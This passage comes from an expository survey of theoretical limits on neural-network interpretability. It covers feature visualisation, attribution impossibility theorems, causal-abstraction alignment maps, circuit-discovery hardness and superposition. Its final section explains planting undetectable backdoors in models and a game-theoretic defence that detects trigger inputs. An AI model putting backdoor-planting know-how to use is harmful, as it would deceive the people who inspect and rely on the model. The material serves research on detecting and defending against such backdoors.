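Ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain why the pictures do so badly, even though they look unlike any photograph. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with NINCO, a collection of photographs of things that don't belong to any ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object activated the network more similarly than a picture and a matching ImageNet photograph did. Some of the difference may come from layout, because the comparison includes where in the image each activation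 occurs and these pictures often repeat one pattern all over. But photographs of the same class also differ in layout, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

A simpler test is to check which class the network assigns to a picture. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) did this in *VITAL* for pictures of the class units of five networks. The Fourier method in the table is the usual one, and MACO refines it by keeping part of the image's frequency content close to that of real photographs.

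| Network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1% | 66.1% | 100.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5% | 9.2% | 99.9% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0% | 24.9% | 89.6% |

A network usually doesn't classify a standard feature visualisation of its own "dog" unit as a dog. The image can activate that unit strongly but activate another unit even more.

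Görgün and colleagues' own method, VITAL, does much better. It adjusts the image until the activations in several layers are distributed as they are for real photographs of the class, rather than maximising anything. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised the class in 67% of the VITAL pictures for ResNet50, compared with 69% of real photographs and 7% of the Fourier pictures. Participants in a 58-person study also found VITAL's pictures easier to interpret.

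The improvement has a drawback, because the method copies statistics from photographs that somebody has already chosen as examples of the class. Görgün and colleagues criticise other methods that use image generators because it is unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. In their own method, it may be similarly unclear which parts come from the network and which from the reference photographs.

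The standard pictures fail in ordinary trained networks, not only in constructed functions, and two research groups found this with different tests. The failure depends on how the pictures are made, so a better method might make them reliable.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

*Don't trust your eyes* also contains a theorem about better methods. The theorem assumes a perfect search, so the observer receives the exact inputs that maximise and minimise the unit's activation, and the activation at each. The observer then has to predict the activation for other inputs.

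Even two very simple functions can agree on all this information. Suppose that an image has two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and compare two units:

$$f_1 = 0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0.1, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2 + 0.9$$

| Image | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 (lowest) | 0 (lowest) |
| (1, 0) | 1 (highest) | 1 (highest) |
| (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The two units have identical visualisations, but one responds mainly to a bright first pixel and the other to a dark second pixel. An all-white image therefore activates the first unit strongly and the second hardly at all.

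The result is worse for richer classes of functions, including neural networks, piecewise linear functions and monotonic functions. An observer who always predicts the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation is never wrong by more than half the range, and by the theorem, no way of interpreting the pictures guarantees a smaller error. For every unit, there is another in the same class that has the same pictures, but the prediction for it is off by at least half the range on some input. The observer can't even be sure whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For convex functions, the worst-case error is at least a quarter of the range.

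A known limit on the unit's slope may help, but only if it is less than twice the average slope between the unit's lowest and highest points. The visualisations determine the whole function if it is constant, or if it is a straight line with a single input, but no image network is that simple.

One of the classes consists of networks "trained with ERM" (empirical risk minimisation), which the definition only requires to be the best possible fit to some data distribution. The proof first builds the misleading function and then chooses labels that make it the best fit. It doesn't involve SGD or photographs, so this is still a worst-case result, even though the class seems to include the networks people use.

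Experiments with people suggest that trained networks aren't the worst case. In a 2021 study by Judy Borowski and others, participants saw visualisations that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two photographs activated it more. They did better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues reply that this doesn't contradict the theorem, because for every unit an observer judges correctly, there is another possible unit the same observer would judge wrongly. That is true, but if training produced both kinds equally often, people would do no better than chance. The result indicates that training favours units whose visualisations are informative, at least for this easy task, in which one photograph activated the unit extremely strongly and the other extremely weakly. Participants did even better when they saw strongly activating photographs instead of visualisations.

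*Probing the Probes* offers modest support for this view. Its pictures for six concepts, such as "cat" and "pool table", agreed with the real images that best matched each concept, but this agreement was judged only by eye.

The theorem also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this using others' measurements of how well people understood 84 units. For each unit, they measured how much the gradient changed direction during the first steps of the search, since a linear unit's gradient wouldn't change direction. Units with smaller changes were somewhat easier to understand (a correlation of −0.36). A second measure of linearity, based on the whole path of the search, showed no relation (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

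### Two functions with the same scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result about attribution scores in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Here the observer wants to know how the output would change if a feature changed. For example, if income has a high positive score in a rejected loan application, would a higher income make approval more likely?

A function with one input is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

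$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \le 3/4 \\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > 3/4 \end{cases}$$

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $g$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the score to be the output at 1 minus the output at 0, so $f$ and $g$ get the same score. That score doesn't depend on how the function behaves just beyond the input, yet raising the input a little increases $f$ and decreases $g$.

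Suppose an observer who sees a score of 1 answers "the output will rise" with probability $p$. The answer is right for $f$ with probability $p$ and for $g$ with probability $1 - p$. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would for somebody who ignored the score and tossed a coin.

Adding more features doesn't help. If a function is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, Integrated Gradients and SHAP score each contribution on its own, so we can replace $f$ with $g$ for any one feature without changing any score. For SHAP, which compares with an average output, $g$ must also be adjusted elsewhere to keep its average the same. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that every complete and linear method can fail in this way if the class of functions is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. The result applies to predicting how the output changes near an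 input, finding features on which a model wrongly relies, and advising people how to get a different decision.

This problem doesn't arise for linear functions, because their slope is the same everywhere. The score is then the slope multiplied by the distance from the baseline, and its sign shows which way the output will move. A single bend between the baseline and the input can break this link, and trained networks have many more. Hanin and Rolnick found about one linear piece per neuron along lines through the origin and an image of a digit, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline averages slopes along such a line. Their count doesn't measure how often the slope at the image has the opposite sign to the average, so we can't infer from it how often the scores mislead.

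### Measurements and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested attribution on trained networks. Inferences from Integrated Gradients and SHAP were often little better than guessing. They also proved an average-case version of the theorem, in which an adversary no longer picks the function. That version depends on how likely each function is assumed to be, and nobody knows what distribution training produces, so the experiments are more convincing. The experiments cover only particular data sets and questions, and attribution could work better on a different network, but they show that the failure is common enough to matter in practice.

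The measurements also show that "the network relies on this feature" can have several meanings. In the example above, the score of 1 correctly gives the difference between $g$'s output at the input and its output at the baseline. It is wrong only as a prediction of what happens if the input rises further. The score might satisfy someone who wants to know why an application scored higher than a blank one, but it would not satisfy someone who wants advice for their next application.

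Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, one can test whether 10% more income would help by raising the income input by 10% and rerunning the model. To estimate how often a random change to several features would reverse the decision, one can try 400 such changes, which typically gives an estimate within 2.5 percentage points of the true rate. These simple queries can outperform many complicated attribution methods.

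This works best for narrow questions. With 30 features, about a billion subsets could change together, and an observer who doesn't yet know which features matter can't try them all. Attribution may still help suggest what to test, and *Don't trust your eyes* similarly recommends using feature visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

### Which structure would help

Both theorems allow the network to be almost any function, but training produces highly structured functions, so a defender of these methods can argue that the counterexamples are irrelevant. The experiments with people support this defence, while the measurements of Integrated Gradients and SHAP count against it. The defender also has to identify the structure and explain why it makes the explanations reliable, because otherwise we don't know when to trust them. *Don't trust your eyes* suggests designing networks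 to have the necessary structure.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, worked out some of the conditions. They start with the set of functions that an observer considers possible after seeing one output. An explanation rules some of them out, and they call it informative if the remaining functions are less able to fit random labels. (The standard measure of this ability is called Rademacher complexity.)

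By this definition, the gradient at one input is not informative if the function could be any differentiable function, because the gradient fixes the slope only at that point. It becomes informative if the observer also knows that the function's slopes and curvature are small. Similarly, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. Enriching the explanation can also make it informative, for example by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a region around the input.

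In the loan example, a score of 1 means that the average slope between the baseline and the input is 1. If we also know that the slope varies by less than 1 along the way, it must still be positive at the input. This rules out $g$, whose slope falls from 2 to −2. Anyone who can compute slopes along the line could check this bound for a real network, but they could also compute the slope at the input, which answers the question for small changes without any attribution method. The bound is more useful to outsiders, such as rejected applicants, if the developer is willing to vouch for it.

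Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations of deep networks currently provide no tangible information, and they find it hard to imagine such explanations satisfying Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The theorems don't quite support the general conclusion, because they leave out, by design, how the function was learned, and so the result depends on how little the observer is assumed to know. An observer who knew which functions training tends to produce on loan data might learn a lot from the same explanation.

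But knowing that a function came from SGD and a standard architecture isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues found that standard networks trained in the usual way can memorise random labels, so this knowledge alone still leaves a very rich set of possible functions. The observer also needs to know something about the data or the particular network. Günther and colleagues note that in image recognition, the gradients of ordinary networks often look like noise, while those of networks trained to withstand adversarial examples are frequently readable. Their theorem about small slopes and curvature would lead us to expect this, though they leave a closer study to future work.

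None of these results covers explanations that trace a network's internal computation, which raise problems of their own.

### When retraining changes the explanation

An explanation can be accurate for one network and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, considers strongly correlated features, such as income before and after tax. Two models can then predict equally well even though one relies mainly on income before tax and the other on income after tax.

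We might want a ranking of the features to be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. No ranking can be all three. To be complete, it must put one of the two incomes above the other, and to be stable, it must make the same choice for both models. That choice is unfaithful to one of them.

The Lean program has checked the four-line proof. Its only premise, the Rashomon property, is that equally good models differ in which feature matters more. The same preprint also has a Lean-checked formula for gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. For two features with correlation $\rho$, the formula gives the ratio between their scores as $1/(1-\rho^2)$, or about 5 for $\rho = 0.9$. The preprint corrects this to $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$ based on experiments. Lean can verify that a formula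 follows from its assumptions, but not that trained models satisfy those assumptions.

Anyone who can retrain a model a few times can check the main theorem's premise directly. If the two incomes keep swapping order in the ranking, the impossibility applies to those trained models. Averaging the scores over many of them gives a more stable ranking, but that ranking may not describe the model that decided on the loan.

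## Many algorithms read into one network

Attribution scores and feature visualisations describe how a network responds to its inputs. A mechanistic explanation also has to name an algorithm that gets from the input to the answer, and the parts of the network that carry out each step. To find one, some researchers first find a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce a behaviour, and then work out what its components do. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for its intermediate results. Either approach can produce several explanations that pass the same test, and at least one popular test is too easy to pass.

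### Swapping internal states

Suppose a language model reads "Anna and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to" and correctly continues with "Anna". One algorithm for this task checks whether the giver was named first. It answers with the second name if so, and with the first name otherwise.

To test whether the model works this way, we run it on another sentence, "Carl and Dora found a coin. Carl gave it to", in which the giver is named first. We then copy the part of its internal state that supposedly stores this fact into the run on Anna and Ben. If the model uses this algorithm, its answer should change from "Anna" to "Ben". If all such swaps affect the output as the algorithm predicts, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the model and say that the model implements it.

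The fact may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first rewrite a layer's state $h$ in new coordinates $\phi(h)$. The function $\phi$ is the alignment map. It must be reversible, because the network can only continue from a state in its own coordinates. One block of the new coordinates, $B$, is supposed to hold the variable $v$ ("the giver is named first"). For a base sentence $x$ and a source sentence $x'$, the swapped state is

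$$\tilde h = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h(x'))_B,\ \phi(h(x))_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{x,x'}\big[N(\tilde h) = A(x,\ v \leftarrow v(x'))\big]$$

Here $N(\tilde h)$ is the network's output when it continues from the swapped state, and $A(x, v \leftarrow v(x'))$ is the algorithm's output for $x$ with the variable's value taken from $x'$. In the usual method, distributed alignment search, researchers train $\phi$ by gradient descent to raise this accuracy, then measure the accuracy on held-out swaps. Atticus Geiger and others, who developed the method, used only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require $\phi$ to be linear.

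### A map that does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, without this restriction, if a network solves a task, then for every algorithm that solves the same task, some alignment map gives an IIA of 100%. The test therefore can't distinguish between those algorithms.

Their theorem needs a few more assumptions, most of them mild. It must be possible to put all the inputs in a list, finite or infinite, as it is for texts and digital images. Different inputs must lead to different states in every layer, which is almost certainly true of a transformer with random weights if we ignore rounding. For each possible answer, every layer must have some state that leads to it. The network also needs enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

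The proof is easiest to see for a single variable $v$. Since every sentence produces a different state, $\phi$ can turn each state into two coordinates, one for the value of $v$ and one that identifies the sentence. If Anna and Ben's sentence is number 1, its state becomes (no, 1). The swap changes this to (yes, 1), a combination that no sentence produces, so the map's designer can have $\phi^{-1}$ return a state from which the network answers "Ben". Doing this for every swap makes the network's answers match all the algorithm's predictions, even if $v$ plays no part in the network's own computation. The map is then a lookup table for the right answers, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting.

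Nobody would build such a map by hand, so this could have been another construction that training never produces. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps by gradient descent on the Pythia language models, including versions with random weights. The task was the one about Anna and Ben, and the non-linear maps were reversible neural networks. An untrained model can't do the task, yet the maps reached 100% at all four model sizes, from 31 million to 410 million weights. These are the results for the largest model:

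| Model | Map | New sentences, familiar names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | non-linear | 100% | no alignment found |
| Trained | non-linear | near 100% | 100% |
| Trained | linear | near 100% | fairly high |

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, which the untrained model doesn't do, but IIA only counts runs with a swap. Without a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ undoes $\phi$ and the model gives its usual wrong answer. A swap usually creates a new combination of coordinates, which the map can turn into a state that gives the predicted answer. The score therefore depends on both the network and the map.

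Gradient descent didn't find a good map for every algorithm. In another experiment, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to output true if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. Non-linear maps matched the trained network almost perfectly to algorithms that compute these equalities, and IIA exceeded 80% even for an untrained network. But for an algorithm that copies the first vector and does everything else in one step, IIA stayed around 50% with every map. Further tests suggested that the network stored the first vector but the maps were too small to extract it.

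### Three ways to restrict the map

The simplest reply is to go back to linear maps. Sutter and colleagues ran a useful test of them on a network whose algorithm they knew. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ say whether each of three pairs of vectors is equal. The target was

$$(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r) = q \wedge (p \vee r)$$

One algorithm first computes $p \wedge q$ and $q \wedge r$, while the other first computes $q$ and $p \vee r$. No test of ordinary outputs can distinguish them. The researchers trained two networks, each to store a different algorithm's intermediate results in its second layer.

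| Algorithm built in | Linear map, correct algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p \wedge q$ and $q \wedge r$ | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference |
| $q$ and $p \vee r$ | about 100% | about 65% | 100% for both |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm, while non-linear maps didn't. However, the training had put the intermediate results into particular neurons, where a linear map can easily find them, so the experiment can't show that ordinary training stores information this way.

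The evidence about ordinary networks is mixed. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, the linear map's score rose roughly along with the model's accuracy, as we would expect if the map were finding something the model had learned. But the score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may perform part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models arranged the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. These shapes are compatible with linear maps, because a circle lies in a plane, which a linear map can isolate. They also cite recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, which are a more serious exception.

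Requiring the map to work on new inputs avoids any assumption about how networks store information. In the test with new names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained model and succeeded on the trained one, which is the result we want. But the choice of new inputs matters, because the map for the untrained model had passed on sentences outside its training data and failed only when the names were new. The test also covered only one task and one kind of change, so we don't know how often a map could pass a test with new names while still doing the computation itself.

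A penalty on complicated maps has some support too. A map with eight layers matched the largest Pythia model almost perfectly at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers succeeded only later, so training made the variable easier to extract. But researchers haven't agreed on how much higher a score must be to justify a more complicated map. They had the same argument about probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations, and never settled it. A practical substitute is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the score is just as high there, it is not evidence of anything training produced.

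Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the relevant features are stored linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to choose. The test with new names seems the best of the three restrictions, because it distinguished the trained model from the untrained one without assuming the answer to the question under study.

### A million circuits for one function

Searching for circuits instead of algorithms still doesn't give a unique answer. In a 2025 study cited by Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and others showed that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it.

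Spare parts are one source of the problem. Suppose that a network computes the XOR of two bits $a$ and $b$. Ten of its neurons fire when only $a$ is 1, another ten fire when only $b$ is 1, and the output is 1 if any of the twenty fires. A circuit works as long as it contains at least one neuron of each kind, so the number of working circuits is

$$(2^{10} - 1)^2 = 1{,}046{,}529$$

If we exclude circuits with unnecessary neurons, $10 \times 10 = 100$ remain. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an algorithm guaranteed to return a circuit in which every component is needed. This is useful, but the algorithm would still return just one of the hundred, and which one could depend on the order in which it tries the neurons.

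*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) defines a vital set as a set of neurons that shares at least one member with every working circuit, so it doesn't depend on which circuit is chosen. In the XOR network, the ten neurons for $a$ form a vital set, and so do the ten for $b$. Removing either set breaks the network, but the network still works without the neurons of any single minimal circuit.

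This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because all hundred circuits compute XOR in the same way. The ambiguity between the two algorithms for $q \wedge (p \vee r)$ is worse, because they have different intermediate steps. Someone who wanted to change how the network handles $q$ would have to look for different things depending on which algorithm they assumed it used.

### Brackets and attention

Researchers often use attention patterns, which show how much each position in a transformer draws on every other, to infer what algorithm the network uses. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what these patterns reveal about transformers that predict the next symbol in a string of balanced brackets. The string "[()]" is balanced, but "([)]" isn't. After "[()", the only closing bracket allowed is "]", because the square bracket is still open.

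The textbook algorithm keeps a stack of open brackets, adds each new one to the top, and removes it when its partner arrives. One would expect a transformer to attend to the last open bracket, and earlier work had reported such patterns. Wen and colleagues proved that they aren't necessary. Let $s(u, w)$ be the attention score that a bracket $u$ gives to an earlier bracket $w$. For every matching pair of an opening bracket $o$ and a closing bracket $c$, and any two closing brackets $u$ and $u'$, the scores only have to satisfy

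$$s(u, o) - s(u, c) = s(u', o) - s(u', c)$$

This condition lets completed bracket pairs cancel out in the attention average. A completed pair has no effect on what may come next, but if it didn't cancel exactly, the contributions from a long string of such pairs would add up and outweigh the bracket that is still open. The two brackets in a pair cancel only if they receive attention in a fixed ratio, which a fixed difference between their scores ensures.

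Equal attention to every position meets the condition, because all the differences are 0. Each opening bracket can then contribute a list of numbers, and its closing bracket the negative of that list. In "[()", the round brackets cancel and only the square one remains. A network with uniform attention can therefore generate balanced strings of any length, although its attention pattern contains no information about the brackets. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform, trained networks reached over 99% accuracy.

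Their theorem assumes a two-layer transformer whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket, and whose layer normalisation omits the small constant that real implementations add. It also requires perfect predictions at every length. A second theorem allows small errors, but for the data in their experiments it applies only to strings of at least 33 brackets and requires a loss below about $10^{-40}$. No training run reaches a loss that low, so the theorems alone don't establish which patterns real networks have.

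Wen and colleagues therefore trained two-layer transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket nested at most four deep. All of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on similar strings, but their attention usually didn't follow the stack. The researchers then trained each design from 40 random starting points and measured how much the attention patterns differed on one string, using the sum of squared differences:

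| Transformers | Average difference between two runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with position information | 2.20 |
| Ordinary, without position information | 2.27 |
| First layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 |
| Purely random patterns, for comparison | 2.85 |

In ordinary networks, the patterns from two runs differed almost as much as random ones. Here, training did produce the variety that the theory allowed. The match isn't perfect, because the theorem covers only the restricted networks, and those varied much less from run to run. But their patterns still changed with the learning rate and with how the first layer encoded its output, and most of them didn't look like a stack either.

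The balance condition was more informative than the attention patterns. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, networks that came closer to satisfying it were more accurate. Penalizing violations during training improved accuracy on long strings. The condition involves both layers together, so nobody could have found it by looking at one pattern.

Wen and colleagues also proved that a large random transformer can be pruned, by setting some of its weights to zero, to approximate either of two networks that do different things. For any one weight matrix, the two prunings can be chosen so that this matrix is the same in both. People rarely make networks by pruning random ones, so this result is weaker evidence about practice than the bracket experiments. Neither result applies to explanations that trace how all of a model's components work together.

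### Finding the smallest circuit

Even when a small circuit exists, finding it can be hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) point out that researchers have designed heuristics for this search without knowing how hard the underlying problems are. They analyse several versions of the problem, including finding a circuit sufficient for one input and finding one sufficient for all inputs.

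The set cover problem shows where the difficulty comes from. Given a collection of sets, we want to know whether some $k$ of them together contain every element. This is NP-complete. We can turn it into a network by giving each element an input bit and each set a hidden neuron, which fires if the bit of any of its elements is on. The output is 1 if any hidden neuron fires. On inputs with a single bit on, the full network always outputs 1, and a circuit of $k$ hidden neurons does the same exactly when their sets together contain every element. So a fast method for finding the smallest circuit in every network would also solve set cover.

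Accepting a nearly optimal circuit may not help. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) consider a researcher who wants to understand a cognitive system through its circuits. They prove that the task stays computationally hard even after many practical obstacles are removed, and can't be approximated efficiently.

These are worst-case results, and the network built from set cover has a puzzle encoded in its weights, just as Blum and Rivest's training data had one encoded in it. People who search for circuits rely on the circuit hypothesis, that networks may implement their abilities in small circuits. If trained networks have this structure, the search could be much easier than the theorems suggest. But a heuristic also needs clues about where to look, because there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose even 10 components out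 of 1,000.

A heuristic can also settle for a circuit in which every component is needed, even if a smaller circuit exists. It removes a component, checks whether the behaviour survives on a set of test inputs, puts the component back if it doesn't, and repeats until nothing more can be removed. With 1,000 components, this takes at most about half a million checks. The resulting circuit can be much larger than the smallest one. If one neuron in the set cover network covers every element and a thousand others cover one each, removing the neuron that covers everything first leads to a circuit of a thousand neurons when one would be enough. The larger circuit still reproduces the behaviour on the test inputs, which may be all the researcher needs. The hardness theorems therefore count against any promise to find the best circuit in every network, but they are little help in judging whether a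 heuristic finds a good one in a particular trained model.

### Present but unused

A circuit search at least checks whether removing something changes the output. Many studies only check whether a feature, such as "this text is in French", can be read from the activations. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade such claims by strength. A probe that successfully reads the feature supports the weak claim that the feature is present. Claiming that the network uses the feature requires changing it and measuring the effect on behaviour.

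The difference matters because random networks already contain many readable features. Take a layer of ReLU neurons, each connected to a random tenth of the input bits. A neuron connected to the set $S$ outputs

$$\mathrm{relu}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} x_i - 1\Big)$$

so it stays at 0 until at least two of its bits are on. To read off whether bits 1 and 2 are both on, average the neurons that happen to be connected to both. If exactly two bits are on in the whole input, the average is:

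| Bits that are on | Average |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and some other bit | about 0.1 |
| two other bits | about 0.01 |

With 1,000 input bits and 5,000 neurons, about 50 neurons are connected to both bits in any pair. That is enough to read the AND of almost any of the half a million pairs, as long as few bits are on at once. Nobody trained the layer to compute these ANDs, and later layers need not use them. A researcher who found one with a probe could easily mistake it for something the network had learned.

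What counts as present in a network also depends on which kinds of readout the researcher is allowed to use. Suppose a neuron's input is the value of one positive feature minus the value of another. If the features are rarely active together, two ReLUs can recover both, one from the positive part and one from the negative part. Shi and colleagues show that in such a case, as the features get rarer, a ReLU readout recovers almost all of their variation, while every linear readout misses at least half. Sutter and colleagues faced the same choice between linear and non-linear maps.

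Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features without researchers having to name them in advance. They learn a long list of directions and represent each activation as a combination of a few of them. Researchers judge the result by measures such as how well a verbal description of a direction predicts when it is active. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and others in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several such measures. High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

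Intervening on a feature is a stronger test, but it needs the same precautions as the swaps, because a flexible enough map can make an untrained model respond to a variable it never used.

### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

If several algorithms fit one network, it may be easier to ask whether two networks work the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026) study this question, which they call interpretive equivalence, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and give necessary and sufficient conditions based on how similar the models' internal representations are. They also present an algorithm for estimating equivalence and try it on transformers.

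This approach doesn't require anyone to write the interpretation down, so it avoids choosing between algorithms that fit equally well. It could help check whether an explanation of a small model carries over to a larger one. It still needs assumptions about how networks store information, because any measure of similarity treats some differences between representations as unimportant. A measure that ignored every reversible change of coordinates would have the same weakness as an unrestricted alignment map, and any two layers that keep all their inputs distinct would count as alike.

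## Backdoors: when an adversary chooses the function

A real adversary can plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden change that makes it behave differently on rare inputs, called triggers, and normally on all others. For example, a dishonest contractor could train a loan model to approve any application containing an odd combination of figures. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspector will find. For some kinds of model, this holds even if the inspector has full access to the weights.

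An inspector in that setting has to judge the model as a whole. It may be easier to wait until an input arrives and check whether it is a trigger. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) shows when this kind of detection can succeed.

### A game between attacker and defender

Let $F$ be a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all the functions that a given architecture can compute. The game has four steps.

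1. The attacker chooses an input distribution $D$ and an original function $f$ from $F$.
2. A random draw from $D$ picks the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $F$ that satisfies

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f^*(x) \ne f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*)$$

4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

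The defender sees a complete description of the function it receives and can draw more inputs from $D$, but never sees the other function. The class $F$ is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1 - \delta$ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least $1 - \delta$ against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

The defender would have no chance if the attacker could choose the trigger. The attacker could take any two functions that differ on a few inputs, use one of those inputs as the trigger, and call either function the original. Letting the attacker see $x^*$ before choosing $f$ can also defeat the defender. For example, if each function in $F$ outputs 1 on exactly one input, the attacker can choose an $f$ that outputs 1 on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender receives a function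 that outputs 1 on a random input, together with an unrelated random input, and can only guess.

### Why learning and voting works

For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues determined the best possible confidence up to a constant factor:

$$\max\big(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big), \qquad d = \mathrm{VC}(F)$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of capacity from classical learning theory, and $\Theta$ omits constant factors. The defender's confidence therefore approaches 1 exactly when $\varepsilon = o(1/d)$, that is, when $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than $1/d$ as the problem grows.

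Suppose that $d$ is 1,000 and that $f$ and $f^*$ differ on at most one input in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the function it has received, and uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input. The chance that $f$ and $f^*$ differ on any of the sampled inputs is at most 1 in 5. If they don't, the labels match those of $f$, so the defender is predicting the answer of $f$ even if it received $f^*$. A known prediction method errs on at most 0.5% of random inputs, and the trigger is a random input independent of $f$.

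The defender repeats this many times with new samples and takes a majority vote, which makes the 1-in-5 problem negligible. If the majority disagrees with the function's own answer, the defender reports a trigger. It is wrong at most 1% of the time when there is no backdoor and about 2% when there is one, so it wins at least 98.5% of games. For other values of $\varepsilon$, the proof gives these limits:

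| Inputs on which $f$ and $f^*$ may differ | Defender can guarantee | No defender can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% (guessing) | 50.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% (guessing) | 95.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |

The last column comes from an attacker who uses 1,000 inputs that the functions in $F$ can label in every possible way. The attacker gives 999 of them probability $\varepsilon$ each, gives the last one the remaining probability, and chooses the 999 labels at random. If the trigger is among the 999, the attacker flips only the trigger's label. The result looks like any other function the attacker might have started with, so the defender can't do better than guessing.

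Smaller changes are easier to catch because a function from a limited class has to be unusual to break its own pattern on very few inputs, and learning from samples produces a more typical function to compare it with. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly the number of weights. With a billion weights, the guarantee is better than guessing only if the backdoored function differs from the original on fewer than about one input in 30 billion.

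### Between learning and obfuscation

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time strategy reaches any desired confidence once $\varepsilon$ is below one over some polynomial. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class from random examples under every input distribution, the class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions.

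The reverse isn't true. A counterexample is a class of $2^n$ functions on $n$-bit inputs whose outputs are all independent coin flips. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but any two differ on about half of all inputs, so no $f^*$ is close enough to $f$ for the attacker to use. This example is contrived, and it needs an enormous shared table of random bits.

Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is at least faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf whose path checks $k$ different bits receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them. If $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on the trigger, they disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. Since the functions differ on very few inputs, those leaves can't both be shallow. A random input rarely lands in a very deep leaf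 of $f$, because $f$ has a limited number of leaves, so the deep leaf is probably in $f^*$. For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and functions that differ on fewer than one input in 10 billion, the defender wins 99% of games by rejecting any input whose path checks 17 or more different bits. This takes no longer than running the tree once.

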